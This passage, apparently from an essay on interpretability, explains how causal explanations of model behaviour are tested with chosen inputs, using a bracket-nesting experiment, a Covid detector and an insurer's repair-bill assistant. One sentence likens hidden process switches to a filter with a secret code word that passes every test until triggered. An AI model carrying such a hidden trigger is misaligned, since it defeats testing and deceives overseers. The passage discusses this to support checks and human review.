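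A causal explanation has an advantage over such a pattern because it implies what will happen in cases that nobody has tried. It is more useful when some of those predictions would probably be false if it were wrong. In the bracket experiment, a million ordinary sequences can't distinguish the two rules, because both give the same answer on every one. A researcher who thinks that a model checks nesting can predict that it will reject )( and similar sequences. If the model accepts them, the explanation is wrong, but if it rejects them, the researcher has ruled out the counting rule with a handful of deliberately chosen cases rather than a random sample.

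Researchers did something similar with the Covid detector. After finding signs that it relied on the background, they combined images of healthy lungs with backgrounds from infected patients' images. The detector performed worse on these, as the explanation implied. The insurer could run the same kind of test if its engineers believe the assistant works out a customer's share of a repair bill from the policy document. Following Harding and Sharadin's method of changing the input, the engineers could set one figure in the document to an amount that appears in no real policy. If they are right, the assistant's answer should change by exactly the amount the calculation requires.

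If the assistant passes many such tests, the insurer has reason to expect correct calculations for policies it hasn't yet written. That expectation depends on the assistant using the same process for them. The assistant might switch to a different process when a policy is in an unfamiliar format, just as a filter with a hidden code word passes every test until somebody tries the word. Engineers with access to the assistant's internal activity could check whether it handles new requests with the process they identified, and send a request to staff when it doesn't.
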